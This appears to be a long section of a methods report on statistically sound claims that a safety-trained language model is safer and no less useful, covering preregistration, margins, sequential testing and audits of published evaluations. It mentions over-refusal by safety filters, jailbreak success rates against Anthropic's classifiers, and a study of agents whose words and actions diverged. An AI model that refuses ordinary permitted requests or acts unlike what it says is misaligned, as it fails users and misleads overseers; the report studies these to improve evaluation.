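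*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this estimated excess. Keeping a benchmark private does not help, because the bias comes from choosing the highest of many noisy scores.

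Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found the same bias when choosing prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that gap is real quality, because the reference value is an average over all the candidate prompts, including worse ones. When they repeatedly split the questions, choosing the prompt on one part and scoring it on the rest, the scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower. That difference is a better estimate of how much luck had raised the original scores.

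Reusing one small test set many times is much worse. Hu and Tang let small models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a set of selection questions. With 16 selection questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Choosing a checkpoint before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking the most favorable one. Yuan chose the step 180 checkpoint in advance. On the routing task, the average loss was 9 points at step 20, 35 at a middle checkpoint and 30 at step 180, so someone choosing afterwards could have reported a loss of only 9 points.

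A developer who uses results to choose among candidates should divide the prompts for both endpoints into a selection set and a confirmation set. The developer compares candidates on the selection set, freezes the winner, and runs it and the comparator on the confirmation set. Only the confirmation results count towards the joint claim. The two sets should not share templates or source passages, or luck on one will carry over to the other.

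The sample sizes calculated earlier apply to the confirmation set. A selection set that is too small may lead to a poor choice of model, but it can't invalidate the final test. A small confirmation set removes the bias, but its estimate is imprecise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new items were enough to make the measured gain correct on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, three times a 2-point margin.

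If the frozen model fails and the developer tries another on the same confirmation set, the set becomes a selection set. Using new questions for each attempt keeps the scores unbiased, but every attempt is still another chance to pass by luck. A developer who wants to allow two attempts should therefore use new questions for the second and an alpha of 0.0125 for each attempt.

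## Fixing the plan before the results are known

Margins, corrections and confirmation sets limit the chance of a false claim only if the developer chose them without knowing the results. The developer can show this by pre-registering, which means writing down the hypotheses, margins and analyses before the results exist and depositing the dated document where nobody can change it. Drug researchers have long had to register their trials. Psychologists took up the practice after a 2015 project repeated published experiments and got significant results in only 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who experiment on language models should now pre-register too.

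### What the plan has to contain

Vaccaro's template covers the exact model versions and prompts, the judge's version and the history of pilot tests. A plan for claiming that a model is both safer and no less useful also needs a margin for how much usefulness can drop and a rule for combining the safety and usefulness results.

| Part of the plan | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version of the new model and the comparator, with instructions and settings; the access date for a model run by another company |
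| Endpoints | The questions and the formula for each score |
| Scorer | The judge's version and instructions, the code that extracts answers, and what happens when judges disagree |
| Margin | The number and the reason for it |
| Sample size | Questions and training runs, with the assumed discordance rate |
| Test families | Which tests must all pass, the order of the others, and any correction |
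| Exclusions | How to score refusals, empty replies and timeouts, and when to rerun a request |
| Stopping rule | How often anyone will look at the results, and the limit at each look |
| Pilot history | Every model, prompt and setting already tried |
| Wording | The sentence to publish for each possible outcome |

For the usefulness claim, the margin and the scorer are the most important choices to fix in advance. The boundary in a superiority test is always zero, but in a non-inferiority test the developer chooses it, so a model whose interval reaches −2.02 fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with 2.1. The scorer is almost as easy to exploit. A developer who tries five judges and keeps the one that shows the smallest loss will tend to keep one that is bad at telling good answers from poor ones. Choosing a judge this way for the safety claim would usually hurt the developer, because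 it would make an improvement harder to show.

Rules about exclusions can also decide a result. *IatroBench* (2026) measures how often models leave out medical information that a patient needs. The registered plan excluded empty replies and averaged the scores for each scenario. The published analysis used individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a high score for omission. Under the registered rule, which the paper also reports, five of the six models show the predicted omissions and GPT-5.2 narrowly does not (p = 0.08). Both rules are defensible, since an empty reply does leave a patient without information, so researchers need to choose between them before they see the results.

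Writing the conclusions in advance makes it harder to soften a failure. For a 2-point margin, the sentences could be these.

| Result | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|
| Both tests pass | The method reduced harmful answers, and any loss of accuracy was under 2 points. |
| Safety passes; the accuracy interval includes −2 | The method reduced harmful answers, but the test could not rule out a loss of accuracy of 2 points or more. |
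| Safety passes; the whole accuracy interval is below −2 | The method made the model safer but less useful. |
| Safety fails | The test did not show that the method makes the model safer. |

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) made its main claim depend on several tests succeeding together. Its registered plan stated that if any failed, "no secondary result may be offered as a partial or consolation finding." At least one failed, and the paper followed the rule. *Before the Choice* (2026) required a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to beat four baselines, with all four intervals above zero. The classifier clearly beat only one, whose accuracy was zero, so the paper left the hypotheses that depended on this result untested. Without the plan, it could have reported only the one success.

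### When the experiment takes an hour

When a drug company registers a trial, the data can't exist yet because nobody has treated the patients. But a developer can test a language model before registering a plan, and Vaccaro points out that trying another configuration takes "seconds and pennies". The developer can run a test ten ways on Monday, register the passing version on Tuesday and run it officially on Wednesday. If the questions are the same and the model's answers don't vary, Wednesday's result will be identical to Monday's. Even a genuine registration date therefore doesn't show whether the developer already knew the result.

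Vaccaro shows how widely results can vary in such a search. A simulation tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

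Public benchmarks are also a problem because both the developer and the model may have seen the questions. The developer may know from earlier papers which benchmarks safety training tends to damage, and can leave those out of the plan. A model that memorised a benchmark's answers may still recall them after safety training has weakened its reasoning, so its score would not show the loss.

### What each safeguard prevents

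| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in a public registry | Changing the plan after that date | Private runs before that date |
| Plan in the developer's own code repository | Little, because the owner can rewrite the history and its dates | Private runs, and later changes |
| New random seeds | Reusing a lucky training run or set of answers | Tuning to the questions |
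| New questions | Tuning to the questions, or memorising them | Tuning to the template or style of question |
| A model released after the plan | Tuning to a known model | Flaws that carry over to the new model |
| An outside party that holds the test set | Seeing the questions; hiding failed attempts, if the party publishes every result | Leaks, and errors by the outside party |
| Registered report | Hiding a failed study; weak designs that reviewers can spot | Private runs before the review |

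For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Of these safeguards, only this one guarantees that failed studies are published, but peer review can take longer than a model stays on the market.

New seeds are enough when the main risk is a lucky run, which is why Yuan's six unused training seeds were valuable. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, plans two complete runs of every system and counts a hypothesis as supported only if the corrected test succeeds in both. A second run on the same questions guards against lucky answers, but the result may still depend on which questions were chosen.

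New questions give stronger protection. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) ran a pilot on 300 texts, registered the plan, and based every confirmatory test on 448 texts that no model had yet labelled. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, plan to have a program generate their questions using a number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. Their frozen plan will specify which future number to use, so they can't see the questions in advance, or generate many sets and keep the most convenient one.

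Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their whole procedure and a rule for which models qualify, then run the test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. To evaluate this, they took tasks with no real effect, such as asking which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories when neither day was lower on average, and looked for combinations of prompt and settings that produced a false finding. On the diary task, 32 of 44 false findings disappeared on the next model. In their own registered run, which covered two tasks, six of seven disappeared.

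Much of this protection may come from measuring again. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do so 31% of the time, so 69% of its false findings would disappear on a second attempt by chance, close to the 73% observed. Removing lucky results is still useful. Waiting without registering a plan would not be enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding under at least one combination.

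A developer who claims that a safety method works in general could commit to applying it to the next openly available model of a stated size. This doesn't work for a claim about one product, but the developer could still commit to using the next judge another company releases as the second scorer. In the study, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

An outside party offers the best protection if it runs the models itself. If the developer runs them, the questions will be in the developer's logs after the first run. The outside party should also limit the number of attempts and publish them all, because keeping the questions secret does not remove the winner's curse.

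For most developers, a public registration and questions that nobody has used before are a reasonable minimum. With registration alone, someone could still register several plans and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that registries make this harder, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and the Open Science Framework (OSF) eventually makes every plan public.

### What registration changed in three studies

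In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated a study of how to tell when a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. The method interrupts the reasoning after each step, has the model finish the problem five times, and measures the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they disagree more. In the original study, entropy that fell at every step predicted a correct answer, but the size of the total fall did not. Cochran registered a plan on OSF before testing four models on two mathematics benchmarks.

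The first finding held up. The second was a claim that a relationship is negligible, so the plan needed something like a margin. Cochran chose a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10. For the model used in the original study, the correlation was −0.02 on one benchmark and +0.41 on the other. The original study had reported this correlation only for the first benchmark.

Cochran had also registered Holm's correction, but the analysis code left it out. Applying it afterwards to the four p-values in the registered family did not change any conclusions, because the largest was 0.0000092, below its limit of 0.05. An earlier version of the paper had corrected for 16 tests instead of the registered four. Readers can see both departures from the plan only because it is public.

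Another coding error did change a verdict. The plan was to compare a filter for unreliable answers with a simpler rule when both accepted the same share of answers, but the code let the filter accept more. The first analysis found no clear benefit. With equal shares, the filter reduced errors by 1.4 and 15.5 points on the two registered benchmarks, and both intervals were above zero. The correction follows the plan except in its handling of tied answers, for which the plan had no rule. Cochran had to choose one after seeing the first result, and broke ties at random and averaged over 100 draws, which leaves little room for favouritism. A trial run of the whole analysis on invented data could have caught both errors before registration.

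Registering a plan also preserves any mistakes in it. Cochran instructed the models to put each step on its own line, but the registered rule recognised a new step only after a blank line. One model followed the instruction literally, so the rule excluded 14% of its answers on one benchmark. Cochran had planned a check with three random seeds and another with different ways of dividing answers into steps, but ran neither.

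Zhu and Wang's protocol, which has no results yet, sets conditions for a joint claim much like the one in this report. They will study how the language used for a model's question, reasoning and answer affects cost and accuracy. They will call a choice of language "efficient" only if the interval for the change in accuracy lies above −2 points, at least one cost falls, and no other cost rises by more than a set limit. If any condition fails, they will report only the separate effects that qualify. They will count a request that times out or gets an unusable answer as a failure and will not rerun it for a better result.

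The 2-point margin and the sample of 240 questions are initial values that can be revised until the design is frozen. A simulation with invented effects first reached the required power at 2,352 questions. This simulation is treated as a check on the design, and the final number will be set after a pilot, but it is better to find such a gap before running anything.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) shows why readers should compare a paper with its plan. It reports four studies of simulated groups of ten AI agents, in which some or all of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect others. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but according to the methods section, the first was not. Fukui registered the second study, which covered 16 languages, halfway through, after analysing the first stage. Its main test combined both stages, so it included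 data that Fukui had already analysed before registering the plan.

One hypothesis in that study counted as supported because a correlation across the 16 languages was above 0.3, although its p-value was 0.064. Fukui had registered the 0.3 criterion 17 minutes before the second stage began. The short gap is harmless because the criterion still came first, but the criterion is weak. If there were no real relationship, a correlation across 16 languages would still exceed 0.3 about 13% of the time.

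The third study, in Japanese and English only, tested whether telling agents to address each other by name would reduce harmful group behaviour. In its first phase, none of the registered predictions about outcomes held. The only partial success was a check that the agents had followed the instruction, which they did in Japanese. Fukui considers the most consequential finding to be a rise in "dissociation", a measure of the gap between what the agents said and what they did. The rise may be real, but the registration shows that nobody predicted it, so it needs a new test.

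### When the plan goes wrong

Almost every study departs from its plan somewhere, and sometimes the registration itself is faulty. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) locked its plan but then uploaded an old draft to the registry by mistake. The draft contained the same hypotheses and margin, so readers can still check those. Comparing the uploaded file with the locked one would have prevented the mistake.

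Under the plan for the last study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". The authors recorded a deviation and applied the rule. That was honest, but a rule this harsh gives less scrupulous researchers a reason not to record deviations.

The registered analysis should decide the claim whenever it can still be run, with any changed analysis reported beside it. For each change, the report should state whether anyone had already seen the results. Plans can also allow for foreseeable problems. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), one agent showed the failure under study in none of 120 pilot episodes, so the researchers dropped it under a registered stopping rule. They still listed the change as a deviation, so readers know that the final design differs from the original.

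### Looking at the results as they arrive

If a developer checks the score during a test and stops when it looks good, every check is another chance to pass by luck. With five evenly spaced checks, each using the ordinary limit, a model whose true loss equals the margin has about a 7% chance of passing, instead of 2.5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

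Drug trials use group-sequential boundaries to keep the total error at 2.5% by setting a stricter limit than the ordinary one at each planned look. Pocock's boundary uses the same limit every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and close to the ordinary limit at the end. The table applies both to the usefulness test that needed 3,150 questions for a 2-point margin and 90% power.

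| | Ordinary limit at every look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| z needed at look 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| z needed at look 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| z needed at look 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| z needed at look 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| z needed at look 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Chance of passing a model whose loss equals the margin | about 7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Most questions needed for 90% power | – | 3,800 | 3,230 |
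| Average number of questions, if there is no loss | – | 2,160 | 2,350 |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is usually the better choice, because it reduces the number of questions by about a quarter on average and raises the maximum by less than 3%. The questions must come in random order, or the early looks may cover only the easy ones. Each half of the joint claim has its own boundary at the full alpha, and the claim succeeds once both halves have crossed their boundaries. Stopping early to concede failure needs no correction, since it can't produce a false claim.

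An anytime-valid test allows a look after every question. It uses a running e-value, which starts at 1. With a 2-point margin, the developer could multiply it after each question by

1 + (x + 0.02) / 6,

where x is +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the comparator is right, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier is then about 1.17, 0.84 or 1.003. If the true loss is exactly 2 points, the multipliers average 1, and if it is larger, they average less. The chance that the running value ever reaches 40 is therefore at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however often the developer looks. If it does reach 40, the model passes.

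With no loss and 12% disagreement, this takes about 2,200 questions on average. But a developer who wants a 90% chance of passing has to allow for about 4,300, so being free to stop at any time requires a larger maximum. The 6 in the formula is roughly the disagreement rate divided by the margin, and the developer should fix it in advance.

Even when testers may stop early, they need randomly chosen questions to support a claim about average loss of usefulness. Zhou and colleagues, whose auditing method lets testers pursue suspected weaknesses, explain that a tester who seeks out difficult cases cannot draw conclusions about average performance. Their method instead tests whether any sizeable group of requests falls below a required standard. This suits a search for harmful behaviour and sometimes takes as few as 20 observations.

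Most benchmarks run quickly, so the simplest plan is to use every question and analyze the results once. Interim analyses are more useful when people score the answers or when each task takes an agent hours.

### The cost to exploratory work

People often object that registration slows research and discourages following up on surprises. Safety methods change quickly, and the best idea in a project often comes from a result nobody expected. Cochran's most useful lead was the unplanned finding that the entropy at the last step alone ranked answers better than the registered yes-or-no measure for every model and benchmark.

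Registration binds only confirmatory claims, so researchers can explore as much as they like before registering and after testing, as long as they label the results as exploratory. Cochran published the unplanned comparison in the same paper under that label. Registration doesn't have to cause a long delay either. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* locked and registered its plan on 3 July 2026 and finished the runs and grading the next day.

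The reply is right about the rules but too optimistic about how people read papers. If reviewers treat exploratory findings as second-rate, authors will be tempted to present them as planned, and labeling a result exploratory does little when a paper builds its main argument on it, as Fukui's does. Registration also takes work, since the developer has to settle the margin, the scorer and the exclusions before knowing which of them will matter. That work isn't worth doing for a developer who only wants to know which of 20 ideas to pursue. But a developer who wants to tell users that a model is safer and no less useful has to make those decisions anyway, and registration only requires making them before the results are known.

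## A worked test from plan to verdict

In this invented example, a developer has trained a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and wants to claim that it is now safer and no less useful than before. The usefulness test has three alternative results, A, B and C, which lead to different verdicts.

### The plan

The developer registers this plan before either model sees the test items.

| Part | Entry |
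|---|---|
| Claim | The new model gives fewer harmful answers than the comparator, and any loss of accuracy is under 2 points |
| Comparator | The same model before safety training, with the same instructions and settings |
| Safety endpoint | The share of 1,000 harmful requests that draw a harmful answer |
| Usefulness endpoint | The share of 3,200 ordinary tasks that the model completes correctly; refusals and empty replies count as failures |
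| Margin | 2 points, or one more failure in every 50 tasks |
| Analysis | Paired differences with two-sided 95% intervals, calculated once, after all the answers are in |
| Joint rule | The safety interval must be entirely below zero and the usefulness interval entirely above −2 |
| Scorer | One frozen judge, which people check on a random sample of both models' answers |
| Control | A compressed copy that human raters found clearly worse; it must score significantly below the comparator |

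The developer gives two reasons for the margin. Users can easily retry these everyday tasks, and the last model generation raised accuracy by at least 5 points, so a 2-point loss would leave most of that gain. The gain alone would not justify the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) objects to margins that rest only on a fraction of a treatment's effect, because losing even a small fraction of a large effect can harm patients.

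If the models disagree on 12% of the tasks and the new one is just as useful overall, it has just over a 90% chance of passing the usefulness test with 3,200 tasks. If harmful answers fall from 12% to 7%, it is almost certain to pass the safety test, so its chance of passing both tests is also about 90%.

The example is simpler than most real tests because no two items share a template or source, and the claim concerns one trained model, not the training method. A real plan would normally include a third test, for over-refusal.

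### The safety result

The comparator gives harmful answers to 120 of the 1,000 requests and the new model to 70. On 75 requests only the comparator's answer is harmful, and on 25 only the new model's is. The change is (25 − 75)/1,000, or −5.0 points, and the paired formula gives

SE = √(100 − 50²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.99 points.

The 95% interval is −5.0 ± 1.96 × 0.99, which runs from −6.9 to −3.1. All of it is below zero, so the new model is safer on requests of this kind.

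Krishnamachari recommends reporting the absolute change first, then the relative change, the interval, the conditions and finally the p-value. The absolute change here is a fall of 5.0 percentage points, from 12% to 7%. The relative reduction of 42% sounds more impressive but is less certain, with an interval from about 28% to 53%.

The developer should also read the 25 harmful answers that only the new model gave. Some are probably due to chance. But if many of them concern one subject, the training may have created a weakness that the overall improvement hides.

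### Result A: no significant drop, but no pass

The comparator completes 2,240 of the 3,200 tasks, or 70%. In result A, the new model fails 208 of the tasks that the comparator completed and completes 176 that the comparator failed, so its accuracy is 69%, 1.0 point lower than the comparator's.

SE = √(384 − 32²/3,200) / 3,200 = 0.61 points

The interval runs from −2.2 to +0.2. It includes −2, so the test has not ruled out an unacceptable loss, and the joint claim fails even though the safety evidence is strong. Many papers would still report that usefulness was preserved, because the interval also includes zero and the drop is therefore not significant (p = 0.10).

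The interval extends only 0.2 points past the margin, but a developer who excused this near miss would be moving their own margin after seeing the result. The FDA is sometimes lenient about near misses, but it is an outside judge.

Result A doesn't show that the loss is unacceptable either. The developer can run a larger test on new tasks, as long as they register it and report both tests. If the true loss is 1 point, the larger test would need about 12,600 tasks to give the model a 90% chance of passing. Adding tasks to the current test until the model passes would break the plan, which allows only one analysis.

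### Result B: a pass that depends on pairing

In result B, the new model loses 196 tasks and gains 188. The change is −0.25 points, with the same standard error of 0.61 and an interval from −1.45 to +0.95. The whole interval is above −2, so the model passes the usefulness test. It has also passed the safety test, so the developer can make the joint claim.

Suppose the developer had kept only the two accuracy scores, 70.00% and 69.75%. They would have to treat the scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, which gives

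SE = √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.6975 × 0.3025) / 3,200) = 1.15 points.

Without pairing, the interval would run from about −2.5 to +2.0, and the same model would fail. It would need about 5,300 tasks to pass with the same scores. The unpaired analysis is valid, but it ignores that both models did well or badly on many of the same tasks.

The interval in result B also lies entirely below +2, so the models would have passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. They would have passed even under the EMA draft, which requires a 95% interval rather than the 90% one many researchers use. The plan didn't include an equivalence test, though, and the joint claim doesn't need one.

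### Result C: significantly worse and still non-inferior

For result C, suppose the plan had specified 20,000 tasks instead of 3,200. The comparator completes 14,000 of them. The new model fails 1,300 of those but completes 1,100 that the comparator failed, so accuracy again falls from 70% to 69%.

SE = √(2,400 − 200²/20,000) / 20,000 = 0.24 points

The interval for the change in usefulness runs from −1.5 to −0.5. The new model is significantly less useful (p < 0.0001), but the whole interval is above −2, the largest drop the developer had decided in advance to accept.

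The joint claim passes under the registered rule. But calling the model "no less useful" in the ordinary sense would be false, because the test has shown a loss. The health-economics consultancy YHEC (2021) reviewed how regulators handle such comparisons and recommended saying that the new treatment is statistically inferior but that the difference is not clinically significant.

Results A and C both have an observed loss of 1 point, but C is much better evidence because it rules out any loss above about 1.5 points.

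### What the author may write

Krishnamachari gives an example sentence for a joint claim about a scheduler, a program that decides the order in which a computer runs its jobs. The sentence includes the 2% margin, an interval for the difference in delay, and an interval for the saving in computing. The sentences in the table below do the same for the invented model. Each should also include the safety interval, a fall of 3.1 to 6.9 points, which the table omits only to save space.

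| Result | Joint verdict | The author may write | This would overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not shown | "Harmful answers fell by 5.0 points. Accuracy changed by −1.0 point (−2.2 to +0.2), so we could not rule out a loss of 2 points or more." | "The model is safer, with no significant loss of usefulness." |
| B | Shown | "Harmful answers fell by 5.0 points, and any loss of accuracy was under our 2-point margin (change −0.25, interval −1.45 to +0.95)." | "The model is safer at no cost to usefulness." |
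| C | Shown, with a measurable loss | "Harmful answers fell by 5.0 points and accuracy fell by 1.0 point (0.5 to 1.5), which is within our 2-point margin." | "The model is safer and no less useful." |

The overclaim for result A is literally true, since the loss was not significant, but it misleads because most readers will take it to mean there was no important loss. For result B, "at no cost" is too strong because the interval includes losses of up to 1.45 points.

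All the permitted sentences should also say what the requests and tasks were.

### Why the margin cannot change now

The table shows what would happen to results A and C with other margins.

| Result | Interval | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 to +0.2 | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| C | −1.5 to −0.5 | Not shown | Shown | Shown |

A developer with result A could turn a failure into a pass by deciding that a 3-point loss is acceptable. If the model's true loss is exactly 2 points, it has a 2.5% chance of passing with the registered 2-point margin but a 37% chance with a 3-point margin. A developer who is willing to switch after a failure therefore gives that model a 37% chance of passing, even though the plan registered the 2-point margin. The EMA draft strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the fact, because it is hard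 to convince anyone that the results did not influence the choice.

The developer might argue that 5 points fewer harmful answers are worth a larger loss of usefulness. Regulators disagree about using this argument at the planning stage. The FDA may accept a wider margin for a drug with fewer serious side effects, but the EMA draft does not let a sponsor widen the margin because of an advantage the trial has yet to show. It recommends weighing the benefits and losses once there is evidence for both. That approach suits safety methods better, because their developers all expect a safety gain and could use it to justify a wider margin. Readers can still decide that the trade in result A is worthwhile, but the loss they accept may be as large as 2.2 points.

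A 3-point margin is reasonable only if a 3-point loss would be acceptable, even if a limited budget also makes it tempting. With 12% disagreement, a 3-point margin needs about 1,400 tasks for 90% power, compared with 3,150 for a 2-point margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* lists a wider margin among the options for researchers who cannot test enough items, provided they report it. The EMA draft rejects choosing a margin merely because it is achievable, and recommends admitting that the trial cannot meet the expected standard. Widening the margin before the test doesn't raise the error rate, but the result then supports a weaker claim.

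Tightening the margin afterwards is less harmful but can also cause problems. With result B, a developer might want to announce that the model "passed at 1.5 points", since the interval ends at −1.45. According to the EMA draft, this amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails, which can raise the error rate when the plan includes further tests. The developer should report the interval and keep the verdict at 2 points. Neither B nor C would have passed a 1-point margin, even if the plan had included one as a secondary claim. More tasks would probably not help C, because its estimated loss is exactly 1 point.

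### A reporting checklist

Medical researchers already have a checklist for non-inferiority trials. *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006) adapted it from CONSORT, a widely used checklist and flow diagram for reporting clinical trials. EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced a revised version that explains, with examples, the items that differ from the main CONSORT checklist.

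*Certifying Compressed Language Models* proposes five requirements: declaring a margin, running the paired test, reporting how many items changed, comparing the sample size with the number needed, and releasing the result for every item. It demonstrates them on two compressed copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, which each answered 1,000 mathematics problems. A typical report would give only the two scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. The fuller report adds an interval from −2.24 to +1.34, the share of problems on which the copies' results differed (17.66%), and the number of problems needed for a 2-point margin (2,730). These additions required no new data, and they show that the small gap in scores cannot support a claim of equivalence at that margin.

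The checklist below extends those requirements to the joint claim, with entries for result B.

| What to report | Entry for result B |
|---|---|
| How the models differ | Safety training only; exact versions and settings attached |
| The plan, its date and any departures | Registered before testing; no departures |
| The margin and the reason for it | 2 points; users can retry these tasks, and most of the last generation's gain remains |
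| Items planned, run and excluded, for each model | 1,000 requests and 3,200 tasks planned and run; none excluded |
| Number of tasks needed | 3,150 for 90% power, if the models disagree on 12% and there is no loss |
| The scorer and its error rates | One frozen judge; error rates for each model separately |
| Change in harmful answers | −5.0 points (−6.9 to −3.1); 75 requests improved, 25 worsened |
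| Change in accuracy | −0.25 points (−1.45 to +0.95); 196 tasks lost, 188 gained |
| Where the new model did worst | Accuracy by type of task; subjects of the 25 new harmful answers |
| The control | The compressed copy scored significantly below the comparator |
| Everything else the developer tried | All other checkpoints, prompts and benchmarks, and any earlier attempts |
| The verdict | The sentence for result B in the table of permitted wording |
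| Data | Both models' scores on every item; the text of harmful answers only for vetted researchers |

If a paper can add only one thing to its accuracy scores, it should report how many tasks were lost and how many were gained. With those two counts and the total number of tasks, a reader can calculate the paired interval and compare it with any margin.

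## How published evaluations measure up

Most published evaluations of language models report scores without uncertainty estimates. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A confidence interval assumes that the questions resemble a random sample of the tasks the claim covers, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions.

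The 16.0% figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately across the review's questions. It also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, 8.1% of which concerned alignment. Papers that use benchmarks to show that a safety method works may be either more or less careful than these.

### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

A claim that compression does not worsen a model's performance is much closer to "no less useful". Besides its data on disagreement rates, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* contains a pre-registered audit of 17 such claims from method papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the audit's entry rule, which left 16.

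None of the 16 evaluations stated a margin in advance. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number, but it was always the measured result. None released question-by-question results for the tasks its claim was about, so no outsider could calculate a paired interval.

Sample size was less of a problem. The audit could not assess it for five claims, mostly because the source left out the number of questions, the baseline or the scores. Of the other 11, ten had enough questions to test a reasonable margin of 2 points at typical disagreement rates, though none of the evaluations named a margin. The last had 1,838 questions and needed about 2,010. These counts are for non-inferiority. Equivalence needs about 39% more questions, so some of the ten may be too small to support that stronger claim.

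The audit's count of claims with too few questions depends heavily on the margin. When the audit mistakenly used reported losses as margins, as described earlier, it counted four such claims. The published version gave that figure for ten days, until a correction reduced it to one.

The public data behind the audit show what the rule "no significant drop" would allow. This table compares compressed models with their originals on one task at a time, often with few questions.

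| Source of the comparisons | Number | Significant difference | Shown equivalent within 2 points | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-compressed models on a public leaderboard | 1,398 | 26.5% | 4.9% | 69.2% |
| One vendor's own releases | 309 | 6.1% | 17.2% | 77.7% |

At least 93.9% of the vendor's comparisons would pass a test for "no significant drop", but only 17.2% have good evidence of equivalence.

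Neither the benchmark review nor the compression audit sampled papers on safety methods, but their results are a reason to check such papers. The rest of this section checks several joint claims one at a time. The claims come from well-known or recent papers, not a random sample.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The comparator is the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the filters. The safety endpoint is the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's own summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters reduced this rate from 86% to 4.4%.

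A fall of 82 points is convincing without a significance test. But the attempts all targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result provides little evidence about other dangerous subjects.

To measure usefulness, the researchers took a random sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The error bars come from the ordinary formula for a single proportion, which ignores any pairing between the two systems.

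An increase of 0.38 points across 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals. A filter can only add refusals. If both rates come from the same conversations and the same underlying answers, as the paper's description suggests, the two systems differed on 19 conversations, and only the filtered system refused in each. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all 19 would go the same way about four times in a million. The increase is therefore real, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.59 points.

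An unpaired analysis can easily miss a 0.38-point rise in refusals. With 5,000 conversations per system, that rise is not statistically significant if the unfiltered model refuses more than about 0.8% of the time. The paper shows this baseline rate only in a chart. If it were 2%, for example, the unpaired confidence interval would run from −0.2 to +1.0 points.

A real increase may still be acceptable. Some of the 19 refusals may have been correct, since real traffic can include dangerous requests. The paper set no margin for this test, but one of its limits for tuning the filters allowed at most 0.5 points more refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The filters would not pass if that limit were the margin here, because the interval reaches 0.59 points, but they would pass easily with a margin of 1 point. Reporting that "refusals rose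 by 0.38 points (0.23 to 0.59)" would have been more accurate than "not statistically significant", and hardly less favourable.

The filters add refusals at a much higher rate when people ask about chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%, with an interval from about 2.4 to 4.7 points. Here Sharma and colleagues did count the added refusals directly. The filters also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. The appendix reports these results, but the headline figure averages chemistry conversations with the many that have nothing to do with chemistry. A separate endpoint for harmless chemistry requests would have made the trade-off clear.

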